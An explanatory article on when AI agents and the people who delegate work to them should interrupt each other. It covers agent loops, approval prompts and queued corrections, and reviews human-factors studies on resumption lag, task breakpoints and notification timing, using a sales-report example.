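# When humans and AI agents should interrupt each other during delegated work

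## What counts as an interruption in delegated work, and who bears its costs?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code, editing files or operating a website. Delegated work is a task that a person hands to an agent instead of carrying out each step themselves. People ask OpenAI's Codex agent, for example, to debug programs, draft documents and analyse data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classes these activities as production rather than consultation. Meanwhile, the person does something else, often for a long time. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who delegated a task worth more than eight hours of skilled human work rose nearly tenfold, and more than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. So when the agent lacks information, or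 the person notices a mistake, one has to interrupt the other.

An interruption is an event from outside that makes a person or an agent suspend or change their current task. Definitions vary between research fields, but *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) makes two useful distinctions. It separates external interruptions from internal ones, which are a person's own wandering thoughts and can't be rescheduled by redesigning an agent. It also separates distractions, which the person means to ignore, such as a progress bar flickering in the corner of a screen, from interruptions, which bring a second task, such as a question that needs an answer.

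### A sales report with a gap in its instructions

An accountant at a retail company might delegate the quarterly sales report to an agent while she writes a memo about the company's leases. The agent would have to read the sales records, add up each quarter's sales, compare the totals with last year's, write a two-page report and email it to the regional managers.

Her instructions do not define a quarter. The company's fiscal year starts on February 1, so the first fiscal quarter runs from February through April, while the first calendar quarter runs from January through March. A report that used the wrong definition would look plausible, but every total would include one month's sales in place of another's. The sales records don't show which definition the managers expect. The agent can ask her, guess, or start on the parts of the job that are the same under both definitions.

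### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program around it, often called a harness, which runs the tools. The harness also manages the context, meaning the text the model can read at a given step: the instructions, the earlier actions and their results. The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that connects them:

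1. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces either a request to use a tool or a message for the person.
3. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

For the sales report, the agent might list the files in a folder on its first pass, open the records on the next, and run a short program to add up the totals on a later one. The whole sequence of actions is the agent's trajectory. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the person.

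The loop can stop for the user at several points. The agent's closing message may be a question, and all work then stops until the user replies. The agent may also have a tool for asking the user a question partway through, as Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents, and the answer enters the context like any other tool result. The harness can hold back a tool call until the user approves it. If the user refuses, the model receives a rejection instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Developers can also cap the number of passes or the money spent, though Anthropic's software sets neither cap by default.

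Settings heavily influence which of these halts happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands. In its automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic's toolkit for developers has a stricter mode that never prompts. It denies everything the developer has not approved beforehand, and denies the question tool even if the developer has approved it. An agent in that mode could not ask the accountant about quarters in the middle of the job, so it would have to guess or end its run with the question.

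### Agent to person, person to agent

An agent escalates when it hands a question, decision or task to a person. A person intervenes when they correct, redirect, take over from or stop a working agent without being asked. A person's reply to an agent's question is therefore not an intervention, though the same words would be one if the person had sent them unprompted.

| Direction | Kind | In the sales report |
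|---|---|---|
| Agent to person | Clarification question: asks for information missing from the instructions | "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" |
| Agent to person | Approval prompt: asks permission for one specific action | "May I email this to the eleven regional managers?" |
| Agent to person | Report of a problem | The records for one region are missing |
| Person to agent | Added requirement | She also wants totals for each store |
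| Person to agent | Correction | She sees calendar quarters in a draft and tells the agent to use fiscal ones |
| Person to agent | Takeover | She rewrites the summary herself |
| Person to agent | Stop | She halts the agent before the email goes out |

A person and an agent can interrupt each other in the same exchange. GitHub's *Steer agents* counts giving feedback while refusing a permission request as one way to steer its Copilot agent, so the agent's request for approval can lead to a correction from the person.

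How soon a user can interrupt an agent depends on the method she uses. A Claude Code user can press the Escape key, which cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. She can also type a correction without stopping anything, and the model reads it after the running tool calls finish and before its next step. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes a slower kind of message for developers, which waits until the agent has finished its current run of work. GitHub recommends the faster kind when the agent is on the wrong path, and the slower kind for extra jobs that can follow the current one.

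A correction has no effect while it is queued. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the documentation for sending messages to a working GPT-6 model, states that acceptance means only that the message has been queued. Steering does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. If the model is waiting for an approval, the correction waits too. Suppose the accountant types "use fiscal quarters" after overlooking a prompt that asks whether the agent may open last year's archive. In an application that works this way, her correction has no effect until somebody deals with the prompt.

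### The stages of an interruption

In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) divide an interruption into stages, using a ringing phone as their example. The same stages fit the accountant. The alert is a notification that appears when she is halfway through a sentence about lease terms. The interruption lag is the time between noticing the alert and starting on the question, and she may use it to finish her sentence. During the interruption itself, she reads the question, perhaps checks an old report, and answers. The resumption lag runs from the end of the interruption to her first action on the memo, so an answer that takes ten seconds to type delays the memo by more than ten seconds.

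Trafton and colleagues explain the resumption lag with a model of memory. Every goal a person holds has some level of activation, and when the mind looks for what to do next, memory returns the most active goal. They approximate activation as

activation = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since it first formed. (The approximation is meant for spans of up to a few tens of seconds.) Suppose the accountant has thought of the goal "explain the lease term" eight times in four seconds. Its activation is ln(8/2), about 1.4. She then spends 32 seconds on the agent's question without a thought for the memo. Now T is 36 and n is still eight, so activation has fallen to ln(8/6), about 0.3. If she has called the goal of answering the agent to mind eight times in the last four seconds, it stands at 1.4 and wins.

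Cues in the surroundings add to the older goal's activation, so a half-written sentence on the screen helps, unless a window covers it. She can also prepare during the interruption lag by fixing in mind what she was about to do or rehearsing what she had just done. Either raises n before the gap begins, but she can't do this if the alert gives her no lag.

Anderson and colleagues list four ways people can handle an interruption: immediately; after negotiation, as when someone finishes a sentence first; on a schedule; or through a mediator, a person or system that decides when to pass it on. Software that carries an agent's questions can act as a mediator, using deferral (holding an interruption until a better moment or a time limit) and batching (delivering several together).

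The stages look different when the agent is the receiver. The alert is a message arriving in the queue, and the interruption lag lasts until the running tool call finishes. No memory trace fades during a pause, because the context is the same text after a weekend as after a second. To continue, the agent needs the task state: the goal, the constraints, the progress so far, the pending steps and the condition of the files or systems involved. Some of this information can still be lost or become outdated. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness replaces older text with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. The accountant's one-word answer, "fiscal", could be lost this way. The files may also have changed while the agent was idle, so that the context no longer describes them accurately.

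A queued correction has one advantage over the notification on the accountant's screen because it reaches the model between tool calls. This is a task boundary (or breakpoint), the point where one step or subtask has ended and the next has not begun. Pressing Escape is faster but loses this advantage.

### Four costs

Interruptions and their absence produce four kinds of cost. People bear all four, since an agent has no salary or deadline of its own. The agent's design determines whether it asks a question, and the accountant bears the cost whether or not it asks.

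**The receiver's lost time and errors.** When the agent asks about quarters, the accountant loses the time she spends on the question plus the resumption lag, and she may forget to check a figure when she returns to the memo. When she sends a correction, the agent is the receiver, and it may drop a pending step or continue with part of the old plan. She bears that loss too, as a flaw in the report or a larger bill. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, says that even generating text can use the user's time and money.

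An agent that ends its run with a question does nothing until the reply comes. If the accountant has gone to lunch, the report is an hour late, which delays her and the managers. The agent could shorten the delay by removing duplicate entries from the sales records before it stops to ask, since it must do that whichever definition of a quarter applies. A person who sends a correction also waits, and has to watch the agent to see whether the correction took effect.

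**Work done on a wrong assumption** results when the agent doesn't ask a question it needed to ask, or when a correction comes late. If the agent wrongly assumes calendar quarters, the comparisons, charts and text will all be based on them, and each further step adds to what somebody must redo. The accountant has to find the problem and have the work run again. If she never finds it, the managers bear the loss, because they order stock based on the wrong totals. For unclear requests, OpenAI advises making a safe guess where possible and stating the assumptions, with questions where appropriate. A line at the top of the draft saying that the quarters are calendar quarters would make the error much easier to catch.

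**Harm from an action nobody checked.** Running the task again does not undo this harm. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that a user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic points out that these copies cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases. Email is just as hard to take back, and once the report has gone to eleven managers, the accountant can only send an apology. The harm can also fall on people who never dealt with the agent, which is one reason OpenAI tells its models to lean towards caution about irreversible actions when goals are unclear. The accountant's agent might reasonably guess at the quarters while drafting the report and ask before sending it.

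Stopping at a bad point can itself do harm. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares the agent to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop partway through. A stop by the person can also do harm. If the accountant halts the agent after six of the eleven emails have gone out, some managers have a report and the others do not.

Asking more questions raises the first two costs and generally lowers the last two. Anthropic lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude more annoying and less useful, and OpenAI considers it often impractical to require confirmation of every step. OpenAI also notes that people who must confirm many trivial actions may fall into the habit of confirming everything, which complicates this tradeoff. If that happens, an approval prompt would interrupt the accountant's work on her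 memo without getting her to check the action.

OpenAI's remedy is for the user and agent to agree on a scope of autonomy, which sets out which goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant sends one message with the dates, hotel area and spending limit for the user to correct. The accountant's agent could do the same with quarters, regions and recipients while she still has the report in mind, before she opens the memo. It could not ask in advance about the missing regional records, because it learns they are missing only after it starts work.

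## What does an interruption cost the person who receives it?

When the agent finds that one region's sales records are missing, it has to interrupt the accountant, who is halfway through her memo. The time she spends answering is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell how long she then takes to get back into the memo and whether she makes mistakes when she does. Published figures for the delay in resuming work range from a few seconds to more than twenty minutes, largely because researchers have measured different things.

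### Why a suspended task is hard to pick up

The activation formula above comes from the theory in *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). The theory treats goals as ordinary memories, which fade and get mixed up with one another. Earlier psychologists had often assumed instead that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a stack, so that finishing the newest goal uncovers the one beneath it, still intact.

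In the theory, the interference level is the expected activation of a goal's strongest rival. Activation fluctuates at random, so a goal slightly above that level sometimes loses to a rival, and the person briefly follows the wrong goal. A suspended goal usually falls below the interference level and can then recover only if a cue gives it extra activation, a process called priming.

The formula implies that longer interruptions do more harm, but that each added second matters less. In the earlier example, the accountant's goal had a value of 1.4 after four seconds. If she doesn't think of it again, the value falls to 0.7 at 16 seconds and to zero at 64. It drops as much in those first 12 seconds as in the next 48, so keeping a question very short helps her less than one might expect.

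Rehearsing the goal before turning to the agent can offset much of this loss. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person who does nothing else can recall a goal about ten times a second, so one second of rehearsal would raise the number of times she has recalled it from 8 to 18. After a 32-second question, the goal's activation would be about 1.1 instead of 0.3. If she rehearsed too much, she would keep thinking about the memo while trying to answer. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, they calculated that one to two seconds of rehearsal per goal was roughly best.

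Even at 1.1, the memo would still be below the newer goal of answering the agent, which stood at 1.4, so she needs a cue to bring it back to mind. Under the theory, a cue works only if she noticed it together with the goal before she left, because that is when the link forms, and encounters it again when she returns. A cue that she associates with many goals helps less. Her half-written sentence about lease terms meets all these conditions, but a generic reminder that first appears after she has left does not.

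### Laboratory tests of length, warning and cues

Experiments with short interruptions support the prediction about length. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. People took longer to resume after longer or more demanding interruptions. Demanding interruptions leave less opportunity to rehearse the old goal. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in a different laboratory, used a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi and also found that longer suspensions and more complex interruptions slowed people down.

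Trafton and colleagues tested how a warning affects people's preparation to resume an interrupted task. Their 17 participants, all employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, planned missions for simulated tanks, which meant keeping track of many fuel and ammunition figures. Thirty times over three sessions, the computer replaced this task with about half a minute of classifying objects on a radar screen. Eight participants got eight seconds' warning, during which the mouse and keyboard froze, and the other nine got none. Everyone talked aloud so that the researchers could count how often they prepared to resume. Participants with the warning did so for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those without it. Most of the remarks counted as preparation were plans for what to do next, and about four-fifths referred to something visible on the screen.

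In the first session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds. The eight-second wait was longer than the time it saved, and the researchers suggest that a warning of one or two seconds might work as well. By the second session there was no reliable difference, because the people without a warning had become faster at resuming. A study this small could easily miss a modest lasting benefit. Still, people who regularly answer questions from agents may also adapt somewhat.

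The evidence on cues is more mixed. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, gave the tank task to 96 students. All of them got a warning lasting two, four, six or eight seconds, during which some could still see the task and others saw a blank screen. Students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first action after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. Keeping the task visible made a reliable difference only when the warning lasted eight seconds.

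Even that result supports the theory less than it first seems to. Students who could see the task resumed no faster when they had longer to study it, while those with a blank screen became slower, perhaps because they were bored. When Altmann and Trafton combined all four groups, the effect of cues narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They also acknowledge that people may have spent the extra two seconds rereading the display rather than recalling a goal. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) offers firmer support. Participants resumed faster if they could take in visual cues before the interruption, and more slowly if the experimenters altered those cues during it.

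### Errors after interruptions of a few seconds

A person who resumes quickly can still resume in the wrong place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) studied this by having 300 students repeat a sequence of seven small decisions, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student judged whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N, whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so students had to remember their place.

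About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a short code into it.

| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step immediately afterwards | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-character code | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Two-character code | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The students lost their place after an interruption but made the individual decisions as accurately as before. After the longer code, they repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one. Their error rate was back to normal by the second step after an interruption.

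They were also barely slower. The first step took 3.0 seconds after the longer code, compared with 2.7 seconds at other times, and the shorter code caused no measurable delay. Someone measuring only speed would have concluded that the shorter interruption did no harm. Typing the shorter code took about as long as an ordinary step of the task, so memory fading over time cannot explain the errors by itself. Altmann and colleagues attribute them to the shift of attention away from the task.

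An approval prompt could plausibly take the accountant about three seconds to dismiss. If it interrupts her while she is copying figures from twelve leases into a table, she might enter one of them twice. The experiment probably exaggerates this risk because the researchers designed the task to make people lose their place, whereas a partly filled table would usually show her where she had stopped.

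### What happens in office work

For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke simulated an office in a laboratory. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager and answered 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two of the rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes with a question by phone or message. The questions were about staff in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

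| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| Errors per email | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale up to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked faster when someone kept interrupting them, and they wrote slightly less. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that they sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. Questions about the task were no less disruptive than unrelated ones, so an agent's question may disrupt the accountant just as much when it concerns her current work.

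The times in the table exclude the interruptions themselves, so the interrupted people did not necessarily finish earlier. Each round also lasted only about 20 minutes, too short to show whether anyone could keep up the pace for a day. The finding is also disputed. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper from Sacred Heart University, reports the opposite, with longer working times and no effect on stress. In any case, total working time is an imprecise measure because, as Altmann and Trafton point out, people can compensate between interruptions for what they lose just after each one.

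*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks during their normal work. The employees switched to the alerting program within 15 seconds for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts. After an email alert, they took more than nine minutes on average to return to any of the windows they had left, compared with eight minutes after an instant message.

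Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed only once the person had stayed with a suspended application for more than 15 seconds. When people had responded to an email alert at once, they took another 16.5 minutes on average to reach that point after first returning to a suspended window. Before returning, they spent much of their time on other correspondence, opening emails at about seven times their usual rate.

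The average of 16.5 minutes had a standard deviation of 27 minutes, which suggests that a minority of very long absences pulled it up. The logs also don't show how much of the delay the alerts caused. The researchers counted any switch within 15 seconds of an alert as a response to it, but everyone they interviewed also checked email habitually without an alert.

Programmers often need time to get back into a task after they return to it. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers. Programming resumed within a minute of the interruption in only 10% of the sessions, and programmers started editing without first visiting other parts of the code in only 7%. Most seem to have relied on the code as well as memory to rebuild their understanding.

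### Where the figure of 23 minutes comes from

Productivity articles often say that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. The figure goes back to fieldwork by Gloria Mark, the first author of the email experiment. *Meet the Life Hackers* (New York Times Magazine, 2005) describes how she began studying office workers at two West Coast technology firms in 2004. Her student Victor Gonzalez sat behind employees for more than 1,000 hours, noting how often someone or something interrupted them and how long they worked on each task.

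Mark gave the 23-minute average in an interview with Gallup, the polling company. It is the time between leaving a piece of work and returning to it, for work resumed the same day. People typically worked on about two other things in between, so the figure does not mean that they spent 23 minutes trying to concentrate. A manager who multiplied it by ten interruptions would conclude that an employee loses nearly four hours a day, even though the employee may have spent most of that time on other useful work.

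Some writers attribute the figure to the 2008 email experiment, which doesn't contain it. The closest number in that experiment is 22.8 minutes, the time people took to answer a batch of emails when nobody interrupted them.

Even the term "resumption lag" has changed meaning between fields. Shakeri Hossein Abad, Ruhe and Bauer (2017), in *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering*, use it for the number of days between a software developer's leaving a task and returning to it. The main measures differ in when the clock starts and stops:

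| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and Trafton | The interrupting task ends | First click on the old task | 3.8 seconds |
| Iqbal and Horvitz, first phase | The person switches to email | She returns to any window she had left | 9.5 minutes |
| Iqbal and Horvitz, second phase | She returns to such a window | She stays with a suspended application for over 15 seconds | 16.5 minutes |
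| Mark, interviewed by Gallup | The person leaves a piece of work | She resumes it the same day | About 23 minutes |

In the laboratory, the computer restores the old task as soon as the interruption ends, and the participant has nothing else to do, so the lag measures little more than the time she needs to reorient herself. Field measurements also include the time a worker spends answering the question, reading other mail, going to lunch or turning to something she considers more urgent. The laboratory figure therefore understates the total time lost to an agent's question because it excludes any detour, while the field figures overstate it because they include useful work and some delays that would have happened anyway.

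Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues studied records of 5,076 tasks by 19 developers and found that the developers' work was disrupted more when they interrupted themselves than when the interruption came from outside. If the same holds for delegated work, an accountant who keeps checking on a silent agent could be disrupted more than one who waits for it to ask a question.

### Do clocks help people who are waiting?

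The accountant may also have to wait for the agent, for example while it reruns a calculation she needs for her memo. Software often shows how much time has passed or how much remains. *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026) tested whether such displays help people resume their work. In an online experiment, 425 participants answered questions about pictures of coloured objects, such as how many spheres were made of the same material as a blue cylinder. After 15 of the 30 questions, the program made them wait 10, 30 or 60 seconds while the screen showed the elapsed time, the remaining time or neither.

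A countdown frustrated people more than a display of elapsed time did, and waits felt longer with no time display than with a countdown. But neither the display nor the length of the wait significantly affected how well people performed afterwards.

That result may not extend to work like the accountant's memo. Each picture question stood alone, so participants had no half-finished reasoning to lose. Tan and Nov also excluded 165 people who had completed less than 80% of the task. If some of them gave up because of the wait, the analysis would have missed part of the wait's effect. For short waits, the choice of display seems to be mainly a matter of comfort. Trafton and colleagues tried showing a countdown before an interruption but abandoned it after pilot tests, because it seemed to hold people's attention when they should have been preparing to resume.

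### What an agent's message can include

None of these experiments used questions from an agent, so any advice about wording has to extrapolate from them. The long delays in the field suggest that an agent should, above all, avoid sending the person elsewhere for information. Some employees told Iqbal and Horvitz that replying to email often meant opening other applications, which made it slower than instant messaging. If the accountant has to search her inbox for last year's report before she can answer, she'll see a lot of unread mail while she looks. The agent can quote the relevant line of the report, list the possible answers and state what it will do in response to each.

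The message should also leave her own work in view. In the Microsoft logs, people returned sooner to windows more than 75% visible than to windows less than 25% visible. They may have kept their most important windows uncovered, so this doesn't prove that visibility brought them back sooner. It does fit the theory. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) later extended that theory to intentions that something a person sees can bring back to mind. A small panel beside the memo is safer than a window on top of it. When she has answered, the cursor should be where she left it. Trafton and colleagues moved the cursor in their experiment so that participants could not use it to mark their place.

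When an agent interrupts someone whose screen it can see, it could remind her what she was doing. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, tested automatic records of programmers' recent activity. Programmers who used these records completed interrupted tasks twice as often as those who had only their own notes. Summaries and chronological lists worked about equally well.

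But summaries don't always help. In *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026), 48 people held a short voice conversation with an AI on their phones, which a game interrupted partway through. Some saw a list of topics marked as settled or open, and others saw an ordinary transcript. The two groups showed no reliable difference in how quickly or accurately they picked up the conversation, though the study could detect only large effects. Almost everyone resumed on the right topic with either display, so there was little room for improvement.

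The theory favours a reminder in the accountant's own words over a label that the agent makes up, because she has already linked those words to her goal. For the missing records, the message might read:

> The northern region's March sales are missing from the folder. Should I leave the region out and add a note, or wait for the file? I'll work on the other regions until you reply. Your memo is open at "The renewal option begins".

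## Does it help to wait for a break in the person's task?

The software that delivers the agent's questions could hold the one about the gap it found in the northern region's records until the accountant finishes her sentence, her section on lease terms or the whole memo. Waiting delays the answer, so it helps only if the question does clearly less harm later.

### Why a boundary should be a cheap moment

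Much of the research on timing starts from a 1986 argument by Miyata and Norman. According to *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload*, they argued that an interruption is less disruptive when mental load is low, and that load is low at the boundaries between subtasks. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, explain why load should be low at those points. A person who finishes a task frees the attention and memory it occupied and briefly hasn't committed them to the next one, and she has no half-finished goal that she might forget.

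Tasks contain smaller tasks, so boundaries come in different sizes. Suppose the accountant is copying rents from twelve leases into a table. One boundary falls between reading a rent and typing it, when she has to remember the number and its row. At the end of a row she can forget the number, and at the end of the table she only has to remember her plan for the memo. Interruptions at larger boundaries should therefore be less disruptive, because the person has finished more of the nested goals.

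### Experiments that varied the moment

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most observers agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps on which observers disagreed. Sixteen students then did similar tasks. At a chosen moment, a news story filled the screen, and the student had to pick a title for it.

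| Task | Predicted best moment | Predicted worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a document | Just after a correction | While typing or selecting text |
| Summarising a short video | After writing the summary, before saving it | While watching the video |
| Finding a professor's publication | After copying the reference, before saving it | While searching the list of publications |

Students were 56% more annoyed and 49% more frustrated when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. They also rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. The timing had no measurable effect on how long they took to do the tasks or how quickly they resumed them, although the software logged events only to the nearest second and could have missed small differences.

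These figures overstate the benefit of waiting. Software that ignores boundaries interrupts at random moments, which usually aren't the worst ones. The only statistically reliable advantage of the best moments over random ones was that students felt less time pressure. In the video task, the news story also covered the picture and competed with the narration, so students may have been annoyed at missing part of the video. Two of the three "best" moments came just before the student saved the file. People tend to forget a final step like this once they have completed the main goal, and an interruption at that point could make forgetting more likely.

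Bailey and Konstan ran a larger test with 50 people and tasks of about half a minute, such as adding four numbers or counting how often a word appeared. Half the participants got a side task of about 20 seconds midway through some of the main tasks, and the other half got the same side tasks between main tasks.

| | Side task between main tasks | Side task midway through |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per ten tasks | About 1 | About 2 |
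| Annoyance (scale of 1 to 25) | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Rise in anxiety during the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 6.3 | 11.7 |

People interrupted midway through a task were not detectably slower than people interrupted at boundaries. The abstract also says they were 3% to 27% slower, but those figures compare the midway group's interrupted tasks with the same group's uninterrupted ones. With an interruption, that group took 19.3 seconds instead of 15.3 to count words, and 32.4 instead of 31.3 to fill in a form.

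People in the midway group made just as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If that is right, an agent that might interrupt at any moment could make the accountant less accurate even during an hour in which it asks nothing.

Even when a side task came between main tasks, participants found it more annoying after a hard main task than after an easy one, and one participant wanted a break first. It may be better for an agent to wait a few seconds after the person finishes a task than to ask a question immediately.

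Iqbal and Bailey (2005) report the clearest effect on how quickly people resume a task, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*. In earlier work, they had tracked people's pupils, which widen under mental load, to find the boundaries between steps with the lowest and highest load in three tasks: planning a route, editing a document and sorting email. In the editing task, load was lowest after the last edit and highest between placing the cursor and typing the change. Twelve people then did the tasks with interruptions at these boundaries or at random moments. They took 2.1 seconds to resume after a low-load boundary, 6.7 seconds after a high-load one and 5.7 seconds after a random moment. So interrupting at a boundary seems to be no better than interrupting at random if the person still has something in mind.

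In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) looked for a way to rank boundaries without an eye tracker. They interrupted twelve people at 30 different boundaries and fitted a formula to 337 resumption lags:

ln(lag) = 6.197 + 0.38 × level + 0.158 × carryover + 0.077 × difficulty

The lag is in milliseconds. Level is the depth of the boundary in the task, with 1 for a boundary between the task's largest parts. Carryover is how much the person must remember across the boundary, from 0 to 3. Difficulty is how hard the next step is, from 1 for moving the mouse to 6 for mental arithmetic.

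Suppose the accountant has finished the section on lease terms, has nothing to remember and is about to click the next heading. The formula gives 6.65, or a lag of about 0.8 seconds. If she is three levels down, holding a long number in her head and about to add it to another, it gives 8.27, or about 3.9 seconds. These predictions are rough, because the three factors explain only 26% of the variation, but they carried over to new people and new tasks. In a second experiment, lags averaged 0.5 seconds at boundaries where the researchers' model predicted short lags, 1.0 where it predicted medium ones and 1.7 where it predicted long ones.

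Even the gap between 0.8 and 3.9 seconds is small next to the minutes a question may have to wait, so the main reasons to wait are to reduce annoyance and errors. Mehrotra and Musolesi (2017) note in their survey, *Intelligent Notification Systems*, that badly timed notifications can lead people to uninstall the application that sends them. If an annoyed accountant turned off her agent's questions, the agent would have to guess instead of asking her.

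### How software detects a boundary

In the experiments, a researcher watched the participant's screen and triggered the interruption by hand. Software has to work from what it can observe, such as key presses, mouse movements and switches between windows. For *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Bailey recorded six people for about an hour each while they did their own writing, image editing or programming. Twenty-four observers watched the recordings and marked breakpoints of three sizes.

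| Breakpoint | Examples from document editing | Average wait for the next one, starting from a fine breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Finishing a formatting command; starting on a nearby paragraph | About 2 minutes |
| Medium | Moving to another section; saving; opening another document | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Coarse | Switching to an unrelated activity, such as email or news | About 7 minutes |

The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second slices and kept only the breakpoints that enough observers agreed on. For each slice, they counted events that might signal a break. For coarse breakpoints, these included opening a program or switching to email, a music player or a news site. For medium and fine breakpoints, they were mostly completed actions within a program, such as saving, searching or switching to another document. The researchers then trained small neural networks to learn which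 combinations of events went with each kind of breakpoint.

The network for coarse breakpoints classified 87% of its test slices correctly. The networks that distinguished between medium breakpoints, fine breakpoints and ordinary moments were correct for 69% of slices in document editing and 76% in both image editing and programming. When the six workers marked breakpoints in their own recordings, the coarse network found 77% of them on average, but for one programmer the network for smaller breakpoints found only 14%.

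The 87% figure greatly overstates how well the network would work in use. The test contained 69 slices with a coarse breakpoint and 70 without, but only about 3% of slices in the recordings had one. In the test, the network caught 90% of the breakpoints and raised a false alarm in 16% of the other slices. An hour of work has 360 slices, about 11 of which would contain a coarse breakpoint. At the same error rates, the network would catch ten of them and raise about 55 false alarms. It would therefore report a coarse breakpoint about once a minute and be wrong more than four times out of five.

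Some of those false alarms would do little harm, because they would fall at smaller breaks or at moments that a minority of observers had marked as coarse breakpoints. But a question held for the next coarse breakpoint would often reach the accountant within a minute or two, while they were in the middle of something.

### What a wrong detection costs

Suppose fine breakpoints come every two minutes and the agent's question arrives just after one. With a perfect detector, the person gets the question two minutes later. With a detector that misses half the breakpoints at random, the average wait is four minutes, or two minutes longer. If the agent sits idle while it waits, it finishes the report two minutes later. If it goes ahead on a guess that turns out to be wrong, it has two more minutes of work to redo.

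A false alarm wastes the accountant's time instead. Based on the 2005 resumption lags, she would take 5.7 seconds to get back into her memo rather than 2.1. She would probably also be more annoyed, and delaying the question would have achieved nothing.

When the agent is stuck, missing a boundary wastes minutes, while detecting a false one wastes only 3.6 seconds. Judged by time alone, the detector should therefore signal readily and accept some false alarms. If the agent can process the other regions while it waits, a missed boundary wastes almost no time, and the detector can be strict.

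### Trials of complete systems

Iqbal and Bailey (2010) describe Oasis, a notification manager that detects breakpoints in a user's task. A program that needs to interrupt the user sends Oasis a request specifying what kind of breakpoint to wait for. Oasis keeps a 30-second history of the user's actions, checks it every few seconds, and signals the program when to interrupt.

Oasis's weak point was detecting breakpoints. Six people ran it while doing their own programming or diagram editing, then marked their breakpoints. They and Oasis agreed on the location of only 43% of the breakpoints in programming and 40% in diagram editing, and Oasis was poor at telling the sizes apart. Retraining it to detect breakpoints of any size raised the share it found to 59% in programming and 52% in diagram editing.

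The retrained version still helped. Sixteen students spent about two hours either designing a leisure space or writing image filters, working however they chose. Each received 16 notifications, some immediately and some at the next detected breakpoint. Waiting for a breakpoint delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average, but it reduced frustration by 20% and reaction time by 25%. The researchers also timed how quickly students resumed their tasks, but they report no improvement in that measure. They set the tasks themselves, so the trial doesn't show how people would respond to the system over weeks of their own work.

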